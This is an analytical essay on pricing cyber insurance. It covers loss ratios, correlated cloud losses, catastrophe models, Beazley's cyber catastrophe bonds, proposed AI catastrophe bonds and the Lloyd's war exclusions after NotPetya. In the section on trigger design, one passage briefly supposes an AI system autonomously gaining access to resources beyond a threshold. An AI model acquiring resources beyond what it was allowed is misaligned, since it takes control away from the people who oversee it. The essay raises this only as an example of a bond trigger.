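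The timing only partly fits his account. Marsh McLennan dates the rise in ransomware losses to 2019, when the loss ratio was already 12 points higher than in 2017. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projects that at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, claims and legal costs would come to 37% of premiums on cyber policies written in 2015 and 129% on those written in 2019. Many of the 2019 policies ran into 2020, so some of their claims would date from the pandemic, but the pandemic is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

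Later figures are harder to reconcile with a temporary shock. Loss ratios fell to 48.7% in 2024, but the average policy that year still cost well over twice as much as in 2019, even after the price cuts. Multiplying the average premium by the loss ratio gives claims per policy of roughly $300 in 2019, $460 in 2020 and $790 in 2024. These numbers are only approximate, because the mix of customers changed over those years and the two ratios come from different sets of insurers. But claims per policy appear to have risen, which means the loss ratio fell because insurers charged much more. If working from home in 2020 had been the main problem, claims per policy should have fallen once companies adjusted.

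Trout is right that insurers corrected the price within a few years and that the business stayed profitable overall. But the average premium per policy barely moved between 2018 and 2020, even though claims per policy rose by about half in 2020. Someone watching prices would have concluded that cyber risk was stable just as it was getting much worse. Premiums reflected the change about a year after the claims did. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), from one of the largest cyber insurers, describes it as normal for premiums to lag behind the cost of claims.

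### What the good year of 2017 proves

Trout also argues that insurers had priced in catastrophe. His main evidence comes from 2017, when two pieces of malicious software spread around the world. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million, and NotPetya, which started in Ukrainian accounting software, cost them about $3 billion. Yet the cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019.

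Most of the NotPetya losses, however, fell on other kinds of insurance. Verisk found that about 85% of the insured loss came from property policies that neither named nor excluded cyberattacks, an arrangement insurers call silent cover. In Artemis' *Silent cyber in Petya loss shows need for dead cat trades*, Tom Johansmeyer, who worked on Verisk's estimates, attributed just over $300 million of what was then a $2.7 billion total to cyber policies, or about 11%. The total also depended heavily on chance, since two companies' claims made up more than 80% of it.

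American insurers collected $1.89 billion in cyber premiums in 2017. If those policies had had to pay all $3 billion, it would have taken more than a year and a half of premiums. Cyber policies actually paid $300 million, spread among insurers worldwide. Even if American cyber insurers had paid all of that, their loss ratio would have risen by only about 16 points. The ratio stayed low partly because cyber insurers paid for so little of the disaster. Property insurers faced most of the claims and fought some of them in court, arguing that the attack was an act of war. They had mostly not charged for the risk.

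A better test of Trout's claim is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers worldwide in July 2024. He cites estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses and notes that prices did not jump afterwards. But worldwide cyber premiums were nearly $15 billion that year, so the insured losses were at most about a tenth of premiums. The market absorbed this loss, but that is weak evidence that it had priced a catastrophe correctly.

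Even if NotPetya had never happened, we could learn little about rare disasters from a 32.4% loss ratio. According to Trout, cyber insurers aim for 40% to 60%, and a ratio below 40% suggests that they are charging too much. An insurer saving for a catastrophe should have low ratios in the years without one, so a low ratio is consistent with Trout's view, but it is equally consistent with an insurer having badly underestimated the catastrophe.

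To see why, imagine an insurer that collects $100 million a year in premiums and pays $40 million in ordinary claims. A catastrophe would cost it another $1 billion. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the insurer's expected annual loss is $50 million, which its premiums easily cover. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $140 million, and its premiums are too low to keep it solvent in the long run. Either way, the loss ratio is 40% in any year without a catastrophe. As with the five firms that made no claims in four years, a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take more than 30 such years to favour 1% over 10% by 20 to 1, and cyberattacks will not stay the same for that long. The 2021 NAIC report qualified its own loss ratios by noting that some exposure to catastrophe remained.

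### Working backwards from prices

If insurers know more than the public about cyber losses, we may be able to infer what they know from their filed prices. Woods and colleagues tried this with the 26 California filings by comparing prices for different amounts of cover. In the filing where the retailer pays $4,964 for a $1 million limit, raising the limit to $2 million multiplies the price by 1.132, which adds $655. If the $655 were all expected loss, the insurer would be estimating a roughly 1 in 1,500 chance each year of a loss large enough to reach the second million.

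For a retailer with revenue of $50 million, the researchers calculated 6,828 such prices across all the combinations of limit and deductible. For each insurer, they then used a computer to search for the curve of loss probabilities that best reproduced its prices, assuming that a premium equals the expected payout. This assumption overstates losses because it counts the whole loading as claims. They averaged the 26 curves and named the result the County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution, after a fair where Francis Galton found that visitors' guesses at the weight of an ox were accurate on average.

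Insurers' base premiums for cyber liability ran from $1,196 to $21,084, nearly an 18-fold range. Some of that reflects differences between products, and the cheapest policy was probably meant for small firms. But the insurers also disagreed about how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger, and no single mathematical form fitted every insurer well. Averaging their estimates helps when the errors are independent, but Woods and colleagues warn that insurers belong to close professional networks and may share the same mistakes.

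The averaged curve gives the retailer a 2.3% yearly chance of a loss between $100,000 and $10 million, which is plausible. But the retailer's expected loss is $428,000 a year, about 60 times the average base premium. Most of that comes from a single filing, which accounts for 99.2% of the losses above $100 million. The insurer that made the filing offered limits of no more than $5 million, so its prices contain no direct information about losses of that size. The computer had extended the curve far enough to give a $50 million retailer some chance of losing more than $1 billion. Woods and colleagues acknowledge this and note that including the filing more than doubled the expected loss. Filed prices can therefore support a rough estimate of ordinary losses, though estimates from different filings vary widely, but they give almost no information about losses beyond the policy limits.

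### Reporting incidents to the government

Better records would address at least part of the problem, as they did for data breaches, and Trout considers standardized, shared incident data critical for insuring AI as well. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would extend compulsory reporting to other cyber incidents in sectors such as energy, finance and health care. Once a final rule takes effect, organizations would have 72 hours to tell CISA about a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and at the end of 2025 it was aiming to publish the final version in May 2026, seven months after the deadline in the law.

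CIRCIA deals mainly with hidden losses. A report has to describe the weakness the attacker exploited and the defences in place, information that lawyers now keep from insurers. Courts cannot admit the reports as evidence, so companies have less to fear from writing them. The proposed rule would apply to more than 300,000 organizations, and knowing the size of that population would let insurers turn a count of incidents into a probability. Insurers would not see the reports themselves, only the anonymous, combined findings that CISA has to publish. Those findings could help an insurer set its base rate but would not let it check one customer's answers against what went wrong.

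A reporting law could help insurers notice a new kind of attack sooner, though it cannot provide loss data on catastrophes that have not happened. Incident reports would reach CISA within days, while a claim can take months or years to settle. How much sooner insurers found out would depend on how quickly CISA shared what it learned, and the law requires it to publish findings only once a quarter.

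## Correlated losses and the cost of capital

Even an insurer that knew the exact probability of every loss would have to charge more than the expected loss if its customers might all claim at once. Losses are correlated when a shared cause hits many insured firms together, and insurers call the resulting build-up of losses accumulation. A loss can be large without being correlated. A fire that destroys one customer's $500 million factory doesn't make a fire at any other factory more likely, so an insurer that covers enough factories can pay for it from the other customers' premiums. If a faulty program costs each of a thousand customers $500,000 on the same morning, the total is the same, but the insurer may have few unaffected customers whose premiums can pay for the claims.

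### Shared software and shared clouds

Property insurers limit correlation by covering buildings in different regions. A hurricane in Florida does no damage in Japan, so an insurer that covers buildings in both places is unlikely to pay for both in the same year. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) points out that dependent cyber risks have no simple geographical boundary, so cyber insurers lack this option. Hospitals in Ohio, banks in Singapore and shipping companies in Denmark might all run the same operating system or rent computers from the same cloud provider.

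*On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes correlation within a firm from correlation across firms. A firm has more reason to buy insurance if one failure can take down many of its computers together, but insurers have to charge more if one failure can hit many firms together. Insider attacks are well suited to insurance because they are strongly correlated within a firm but only weakly across firms. Worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, can strike thousands of firms at once.

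The same two researchers used records of attacks on decoy computers to measure correlation across firms, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, a summary of their companion paper. These records show whether attacks arrive together, but they are weaker evidence about losses, because two firms under the same attack may have very different defences.

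Awiszus and colleagues further divide correlated cyber risks into systematic risks, which come from a common weakness such as a flaw in software that many firms use, and systemic risks, which spread from firm to firm, as a worm does. An insurer can model a systematic risk by treating the rate of incidents as random. The rate is low in most years, but it jumps for every user when someone discovers a flaw in common software. Systemic risks are harder to model because the insurer needs to know how firms connect to one another.

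A firm may not know what it shares with others. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) describes the 2021 fire at a data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud. Some customers lost their backups too, because the backups were in the building that burned down. Before the fire, those customers could have truthfully told an insurer that they kept backups.

### A thousand firms

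Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. On average ten firms claim each year, so expected losses are $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims is usually close to ten. Only about one year in 200 has more than 19 claims, or $190 million in losses.

European Union rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. In this example, the insurer already collects $100 million to pay expected losses, so it needs another $90 million of capital. If investors want a 10% return, that capital costs $9 million a year, which brings each firm's premium to about $109,000 before expenses.

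Now suppose all the firms use one cloud provider, and once a century a failure there costs 30% of them $10 million each. This adds 0.3 percentage points to each firm's yearly chance of a loss. The chance from all other causes is 0.7%, so the total is still 1% and expected losses are still $100 million. But when the provider fails, 300 firms claim together, along with about five others that have unrelated losses, and the insurer pays about $3.05 billion. The insurer has to hold capital for this because it happens more often than once in 200 years.

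The last column of the table shows what happens if the firms instead use ten providers, each serving 100 firms. Each provider fails once a century, independently of the others, and each failure causes losses at 30% of that provider's customers.

| | Independent losses | One shared provider | Ten providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost of a 1-in-200 year | $190 million | $3.05 billion | $440 million |
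| Capital needed | $90 million | $2.95 billion | $340 million |
| Cost of capital at 10% | $9 million | $295 million | $34 million |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | $109,000 | $395,000 | $134,000 |

With one shared provider, the premium is 3.6 times as high as with independent losses, although no firm has become riskier. Expected loss makes up 92% of the premium in the first column and 25% in the second. Someone who mistook the $395,000 premium for expected loss would conclude that each firm had a 4% chance of a claim. The exact premium depends on how the insurer counts its capital. The reserve formula in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) subtracts the whole premium from the bad year's cost, since the loading can also pay claims, and gives a premium of about $368,000.

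Insuring more firms wouldn't lower the premium if they all shared one provider. With 10,000 firms, it would stay at $395,000, because the provider's failure would hit 3,000 of them. If the firms' losses were independent, it would fall to about $103,000, because average losses are more predictable in a larger group.

Spreading customers across cloud providers works much better. Lopez and Nkameni recommend that insurers balance the share of customers on each provider, much as property insurers limit how much they cover in one place. A single insurer could do this by turning away some users of the biggest providers, but those customers would then have to find another insurer or go without cover, so insurers as a group could not do it unless firms changed providers. Insurers can also exclude losses from the shared cause, as many do with war, but then they no longer charge for that risk.

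A shared provider may make each firm safer while raising its premium. If moving to the cloud cut the chance of a loss from other causes to 0.5%, each firm's total chance of a loss would fall from 1% to 0.8%. But the insurer would still have to prepare for 300 claims at once, so the premium would be about $375,000. The extra cost covers the capital that must be held because the whole group depends on one provider, and it doesn't imply that any one firm is careless.

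The premium can also fail to reflect a disaster at all. Suppose the shared failure comes once in 250 years but hits 75% of the firms. Each firm's chance of a loss is still 1%, and the failure would cost $7.5 billion. But the insurer only has to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200 year, which now costs about $160 million because the provider's failure is too rare to affect it. An insurer that held only the required capital would charge about $106,000, less than if the losses were independent. A cautious insurer or its reinsurers might insist on more capital. An outsider therefore can't infer anything about extreme losses from the premium without knowing which capital rule the insurer used.

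### How cyber catastrophe models work

In the example, the probability and size of the shared failure are given. Real insurers get them from a catastrophe model, which simulates many possible events, estimates what each would cost the insurer's customers, and applies the terms of their policies. Lopez and Nkameni's cloud model shows how the middle step works. For a customer whose backup plan starts before the outage ends, the loss is

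loss = a × (U + b(T − U) + bV/2)

where a is the cost of a full day's interruption, T the length of the outage in days, U the time until the backup plan starts, b the share of the loss that continues despite the backup, and V the time the customer needs to recover after the cloud service returns. The last term is halved because the model assumes that losses decline steadily to zero during recovery.

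A rough rule from a 2018 Lloyd's report, which Lopez and Nkameni discuss, sets the cost of a day's outage at 1/365 of annual revenue, or $1 million for a firm with revenue of $365 million. In a five-day outage followed by a four-day recovery, if the firm's backup starts after two days and removes 60% of the loss, the firm loses $4 million: $2 million before the backup starts, $1.2 million while it runs and $0.8 million during recovery. Without a backup it would lose $7 million. An insurer with 300 such customers on the failed provider would face losses of $1.2 billion if all of them had backups and $2.1 billion if none did, before deductibles and limits.

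A full catastrophe model also needs a probability for each event. The modeller uses these probabilities to simulate many thousands of years, then ranks the years by cost. The cost that is exceeded in only one year out of 200 determined the capital in the thousand-firm example. Hurricane modellers can check their probabilities against more than a century of storms. Cyber modellers rely heavily on expert judgement because they have only a handful of large events, most of which involved software that firms have since replaced. Lopez and Nkameni avoid this difficulty with a stress test, in which they assume that a provider has failed and check whether the insurer would survive.

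Published loss estimates can differ widely without contradicting each other, because they measure different things. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that a hypothetical attack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, most of which insurers would not pay. *Cloud Down* (2018), an earlier report by Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, considered an outage of three to six days at one of the three largest cloud providers in the United States. It estimated total losses of $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Both reports estimate the cost of a particular scenario, not the losses in a 1-in-200 year.

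A fairer test of disagreement is to run different models on the same market and compare their estimates of the same quantity. When the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter did this in *Through the Looking Glass* (2023), the models' estimates of worldwide insured losses in a 1-in-200 year ranged from about $16 billion to $33 billion. A factor of two is modest for events that nobody has observed, although modellers who consult the same experts could also agree and be wrong. The difference still affects the price. If a second model halved the estimated cost of the bad year in the thousand-firm example, the premium would fall from $395,000 to about $243,000 with no change in expected losses.

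### What the CrowdStrike outage tested

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 is a good recent example of a correlated loss. It made Windows computers crash and fail to restart, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries lost their systems on the same day, so spreading customers across countries and sectors would have given an insurer little protection.

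Parametrix, which monitors cloud services for insurers, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. The worldwide total must have been higher, since many victims were smaller or outside the United States. The estimates of insured losses that Trout cites, $400 million to $1.5 billion, are in the same range.

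CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. In Lopez and Nkameni's formula, T was short and most of the cost came from V. Many cyber policies pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, so firms that recovered quickly had little or nothing to claim.

The outage therefore tested whether insurers knew which customers shared a supplier, and it gave modellers a measurement of how long firms take to recover. It put little strain on insurers' capital, because even the highest estimate of insured losses is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for a 1-in-200 year. Nobody stole data or destroyed backups, but an attacker who gained control of the same update system might have. Modellers most need to know how often such an attack will succeed, and they can learn little about that from an accident.

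### The price of cyber catastrophe bonds

Cyber catastrophe bonds have public prices. Beazley arranged the first one in January 2023, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2023). Investors put up $45 million for a year in return for interest. If a single event cost Beazley more than $300 million, they would cover the excess, up to the full $45 million.

Beazley has since sold larger bonds in several classes, each covering a different range of losses. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) gives the terms of Beazley's $300 million issue from December 2025. The modelled figures come from the modelling company RMS. The multiple in the last column is the interest divided by the expected loss.

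| Class | Covers part of Beazley's losses between | Modelled yearly chance of any loss to investors | Modelled expected loss | Interest | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion and $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $600 million and $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $500 million and $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Beazley's modellers estimate a 2.33% yearly chance of an event costing it more than $500 million, and a 0.98% chance of one costing more than $1 billion. By these estimates, about two in five events that cost Beazley more than $500 million would cost it more than $1 billion. An outsider could not learn these odds from the premium of any firm that Beazley insures.

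The interest is less informative about the risk than the modelled probabilities. It sets a rough upper limit on the average loss investors expect, because they would not accept 7% if they expected to lose more than that. But the modelled expected loss for Class A is 0.82%, so investors might think the true risk is several times higher and still buy. Expected loss is also a smaller share of the interest for the rarest losses, at about 20% for Class C and only 12% for Class A, so prices become less informative about risk as the disasters become more extreme.

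Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that AM Best compared cyber bonds with property bonds, which had an average multiple of 2.97 in 2025. At that multiple, Class A would pay about 2.4%. The rarity of the covered losses may explain part of the gap, but even Class C, which covers the least rare losses, pays well above the property multiple. Multiples on cyber bonds have been falling, and AM Best suggests that investors may now trust these insurers more because they have been open about their models and customers. According to Artemis, executives at Gallagher Securities, which structures Beazley's bonds, think the extra charge for novelty has largely gone. AM Best is less sure, and Gallagher has an interest in telling insurers that bonds have become cheap.

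Investors do not seem to have demanded higher interest rates after the CrowdStrike outage. Artemis reported an expected rate of 13.25% on a bond that Beazley offered in May 2024, two months before the outage, and the rates in the table are all lower. The comparison is loose because the bonds cover different ranges of losses. An earlier $140 million Beazley bond was in force during the outage. It matured, and the issuer redeemed it in January 2026, according to a Bermuda Stock Exchange notice, *Delisting of PoleStar Re Ltd Series 2024-1 Class A* (2026).

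The market is still small. AM Best counted $1.235 billion of cyber bonds in the main format for institutional investors at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of even the lower estimate for a 1-in-200 year. Beazley alone accounted for $670 million of cyber catastrophe bonds (Gallin, 2025, *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond*). It went back to investors in November 2026 for at least $200 million more (Artemis, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). Chubb's latest bond, which covers its total cyber losses over a year instead of losses from a single event, pays 8.5%, according to Artemis. With so few issuers, a change in one insurer's reputation or in investors' appetite can move prices across the whole market.

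### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Some authors want AI developers to issue similar bonds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, and lists catastrophe bonds among the ways to cover extreme AI risks. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) sets out a detailed proposal. A developer would create a separate company to issue the bond and hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest each year, and a defined AI disaster would release some or all of the money to pay for the harm. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover in order to operate.

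The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount, which gives interest of 10% to 14%. That interest is 5 to 7 times the expected loss, a multiple that, measured as in Beazley's table, is consistent with recent cyber bonds. The 2% has much less support, because AI modellers have neither a record of such disasters nor an insurer's portfolio to work from. With the same multiples, an expected loss of 0.5% would mean interest of 2.5% to 3.5%, and one of 5% would mean 25% to 35%. The price could add information to the modeller's assumption only if investors formed their own estimates.

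AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying about $10 million each could support a total of $350 million to $500 million of cover. Trout's proposed mandate would require at least $2 billion. At 10% to 14% of the amount covered, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million to $280 million a year. AI Frontiers calls its estimate a floor and says regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

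Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm rarely moves the stock market. But an AI disaster would probably push down the shares of AI companies, which many of the same investors own. They would lose on both the bonds and the shares, so they would want more interest on AI bonds. If they wanted 8 percentage points above expected loss for an unrelated risk and 11 for this one, a bond with a 2% expected loss would pay 13% instead of 10%. The interest rate could then rise because investors had bought more AI shares, even if AI had become no more dangerous. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks, but they would want the interest to cover the cost of hedging.

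The choice of trigger also matters, because investors price the event that would cost them money. AI Frontiers considers three triggers, which are court awards, measurable events and total losses across the industry. Court awards would be closest to the harm a developer is liable for, but investors might wait years to learn whether they had lost. They would find out sooner with a measurable event. The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, lists a $13.75 million deal that the reinsurer Hannover Re arranged in 2024, in which payment depends on the length of cloud outages. The length of an outage is easy to measure. AI Frontiers' example, an AI system autonomously gaining access to resources above some threshold, is much harder to define, and it could happen without causing a disaster. A trigger based on losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was at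 fault, but the bond's price would then contain no information about individual developers.

AI Frontiers proposes restoring some of that information through an independent Catastrophic Risk Index, which would score each developer's safety practices and raise or lower its interest rate. This could reward careful developers. But if a formula sets the surcharge from the score, an outsider could learn just as much by reading the score. The market would add information only if investors could disagree with the score, for example by demanding more interest from one of two developers with equal scores and identical triggers.

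AI Frontiers argues that even a failed sale would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they could not model the risk, did not trust the trigger or already owned too many AI shares. Surveys by Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that a refusal to buy may show only that investors don't know the odds.

A bond can help show how likely investors think a catastrophe is, even if it covers only a small part of the damage. A developer could sell $50 million of bonds that pay out only if its AI causes more than $10 billion of harm, and another $50 million that pay out for harm above $1 billion. The money would compensate few victims, but the gap between the two prices would help estimate how much rarer investors thought the larger disaster was. The estimate would be very rough, because investors in Beazley's bonds already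 charge a proportionally larger markup over expected losses when the losses are rarer, and at $10 billion the markup could be nearly the whole price.

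## War exclusions in cyber insurance

An insurer that doesn't want to hold capital against a shared disaster can exclude it from its policies. In the example of a thousand firms that depend on one cloud provider, each firm pays $395,000 a year. Suppose that only an attack by a foreign state could bring the provider down, and the insurer adds an exclusion for state attacks. The policies then cover only each firm's 0.7% chance of an unrelated $10 million loss. Expected losses fall to $70 million, a 1-in-200 year costs about $150 million, and the premium drops to about $78,000. Each firm still has a 1% chance of a loss, but it now bears the risk of a state attack itself.

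The price cut is also a poor measure of the risk the firms have taken back. Only $30,000 of the $317,000 reduction was expected loss, and the other $287,000 was the cost of capital. Treating the whole reduction as expected loss would overstate the chance of a state attack about tenfold.

Limits and sublimits still leave part of a loss insured. If a state attack costs a firm $10 million, a policy with a $5 million limit pays $5 million, as it would for any other cause. A sublimit caps the payout for one cause, so if the policy also has a $1 million sublimit for state attacks, it pays $1 million. If the policy excludes state attacks, it pays nothing. With silent cover, the insurer may owe the full amount without having charged for it, so adding an exclusion may not lower the premium.

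In 2019 Lloyd's told its underwriters to end "silent" cyber cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes cyber losses. Lloyd's *Cyber Underwriting* (2022), a presentation to a US Treasury committee, reports that by 2022, 97.2% of policies had a clause that explicitly included or excluded them. By then, property insurers had spent years in court over the NotPetya cyberattack. Most of the insured losses from that attack had fallen on silent cover.

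### NotPetya and the insurers who refused to pay

The attackers broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a program that businesses used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government. They hid a back door in its updates, and the NotPetya malware spread through it on 27 June 2017. NotPetya encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand. The American drug maker Merck ran M.E.Doc on a server in its Ukrainian office. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the New Jersey appeals court ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). The malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where the oil company Rosneft was among the victims.

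In February 2018, the American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for the attack. Kroll, a security firm working for Merck's insurers, also concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely responsible. Most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

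Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under 26 property policies. It won in the trial court in December 2021 and again on appeal in May 2023. By then many insurers had settled, and the remaining eight were contesting about $699 million.

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit NotPetya, but argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. The appeal judges disagreed because New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, resolving doubts in the customer's favour, and because courts had applied such clauses only to losses connected with military action. In a case from the Vietnam War, the exclusion applied when a flare dropped by an aircraft burned down a milk plant near Saigon, because the flare was part of a military operation. But insurers had to pay when hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner. The judges thought an attack on a supplier of accounting software was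 too far from any military objective even if a state was behind it, so they never decided whether Russia was responsible.

The trial judge also said that insurers knew states were carrying out cyberattacks and had not updated their wording. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, argues that the trial court wrongly read a requirement of "traditional" warfare into a clause that does not contain that word. The clause does apply in peacetime, which makes it harder to limit to war. But it grew out of disputes over ships, soldiers and bombed buildings, and insurers were asking courts to extend it to a kind of attack its drafters had not described.

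Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's Supreme Court could hear the case. S&P Global reported that Zurich had used the same exclusion to refuse a claim from the food company Mondelez, also under a property policy. Mondelez sued for $100 million and settled in 2022. The terms of both settlements are confidential, so other insurers could not learn how much an old war exclusion was worth.

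### The Lloyd's clauses

At Lloyd's, many separate groups of underwriters, called syndicates, sell insurance under common rules. Those rules already required most policies to exclude war. Lloyd's knew of more than 40 war exclusion clauses in use, the most common of which dated from 1938. In November 2021, shortly before the trial judge ruled for Merck, the underwriters' trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association, published four model war exclusions for cyber policies.

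Lloyd's Market Bulletin Y5381, of 16 August 2022, then required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks from 31 March 2023, as Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains. At a minimum, a policy had to exclude war and any state-backed attack that significantly impaired a country's security or ability to function. It also had to state whether it covered computers outside the affected country, set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state, and define its key terms. Syndicates could use the model clauses or write their own.

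| Model clause | State cyberattacks it excludes | State cyberattacks the policy still covers |
|---|---|---|
| LMA5564 (No. 1) | All | None |
| LMA5565 (No. 2) | Those in a war, and those that do major harm to a state | Others, up to a sublimit |
| LMA5566 (No. 3) | The same as No. 2 | Others, without the special sublimit |
| LMA5567 (No. 4) | The same as No. 3, with an exception for computers outside the harmed state | Others, and some losses outside the harmed state |

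The original versions of the last three also excluded retaliatory cyberattacks between major powers. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated 25 November 2021, lists these powers as China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The exclusion for retaliatory attacks applied only if at least two of them suffered major harm. The January 2023 version, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (LMA5567A), drops the list.

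The revision also changed what counts as a state attack. The 2021 clause applied to the use of a computer "by or on behalf of a state". The 2023 clause requires that the state carry out, direct or control the attack, which is harder to prove when a gang acts in a government's interest without taking orders. But the revision broadened the definition in another way, adding copying and removing information to disrupting, manipulating or destroying it. An insurer can therefore refuse to pay for ordinary espionage under *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), which excludes every state cyberattack.

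Attributing an attack to a state caused more trouble. Under the 2021 clauses, the main evidence was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible and withhold payment. If the government took too long or declined to blame anyone, the insurer had to prove state responsibility with other evidence. The 2023 version removed the provision that let insurers withhold payment during the wait. The insurer and customer now consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official statement, and the insurer still bears the burden of proof. A second set of revised clauses, marked B, omits attribution. Syndicates that use them must explain to Lloyd's how they expect to handle attribution, according to the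 Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025).

Outside a war, Nos. 2 to 4 exclude an attack only if it has a "major detrimental impact" on a state. The impact can be on the state's security or defence, or on its functioning if the attack disrupts an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities. The clauses give no figure for "major" in money, people affected or days of disruption. Lockton's *Cyber insurance* notes that the list of essential services is not exhaustive, so whether an attack on transport or telecommunications qualifies may depend on the insurer's own analysis.

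Lloyd's updated its rules in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (May 2024). From 2025, it banned clauses that covered cyberattacks carried out as part of a conventional war but striking countries outside it. Syndicates could still sell this cover if they granted it explicitly, for example in a separate product. By 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association listed more than 30 wordings from insurers and brokers. Some do not apply the major-harm exclusion if the attack affects only the insured company. Two firms whose policies both have a "war exclusion" may therefore have bought different cover, and their premiums are not directly comparable.

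### Criminals whom a state tolerates

Suppose a criminal gang works from a country whose police leave it alone as long as it attacks only foreigners. Its ransomware spreads further than the gang intended. It shuts down hospitals across country A, seriously disrupting health care there, and stops a factory in country B.

Under the 2023 clauses, the insurers should pay. The gang's government did not direct or control the attack, so it was not a state attack, even under No. 1. The older phrase "on behalf of" would give insurers a slightly stronger case for refusing to pay, for instance if the gang chose its targets to please the government.

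If an intelligence officer had ordered the attack, the result would depend on the clause and on where the damage occurred.

| Circumstances | Does No. 1 allow payment? | Does No. 3? | Does No. 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only tolerates the gang | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State directs the attack, a few firms suffer, no major harm to any state | No | Yes | Yes |
| State directs it, country A suffers major harm, hospital in A claims | No | No | No |
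| State directs it, country A suffers major harm, factory in B claims | No | No | Yes |
| State directs it as part of a war, factory in B claims | No | No | No |

The major-harm test depends on the attack's effect, not the attackers' intent, so it doesn't matter to that test that the malware spread by accident. But the factory's claim under No. 3 might depend on one conversation between an officer and a gang member, and neither the factory nor its insurer is likely to have evidence of it.

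The last row shows a gap in No. 4's protection for bystanders. The exception for computers outside the harmed state applies only to the major-harm exclusion, so if the attack is part of a war, the policy pays nothing in any country. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, so under LMA5567A an insurer could argue that NotPetya was part of that war and refuse to cover Merck's losses anywhere. Merck could reply that the attack had no military purpose, as the New Jersey judges found. The new clause at least mentions cyberattacks, but another NotPetya could still end up in court.

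In August 2026 American prosecutors charged 17 members of a hacking group with intrusions into universities, companies and government agencies, many of them on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) concludes that cyber policies would probably pay for attacks like these, because breaking into a company rarely does major harm to a state. That is right for No. 4 in peacetime, though the revised No. 1 would exclude such attacks. But the United States and Israel struck Iran in February 2026, and Rosanes reports that Iranian-linked hackers have since stepped up attacks on American targets. If an insurer could show that one of these newer attacks was part of a war, it would not need to show major harm to a state.

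### Excluding infrastructure instead

An insurer can avoid much of the argument about who attacked by excluding certain failures regardless of cause. A Beazley policy form (2021) excludes first-party losses from the failure of satellites, power, utilities or telecommunications, including the internet, that the insured company does not directly control. If a regional blackout stops a factory, the insurer only has to show that the power failed and that the insured company did not directly control the supply. Munich Re's *What if a major cyber attack strikes critical infrastructure?* calls such exclusions common practice.

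Lloyd's allows syndicates to replace the major-harm test with a broad infrastructure exclusion and a test of whether a state responds to the attack with force. This alternative is easier to apply, but the infrastructure exclusion removes cover for accidental failures as well as attacks. The premium would therefore contain little information about how likely a long blackout is, whatever its cause.

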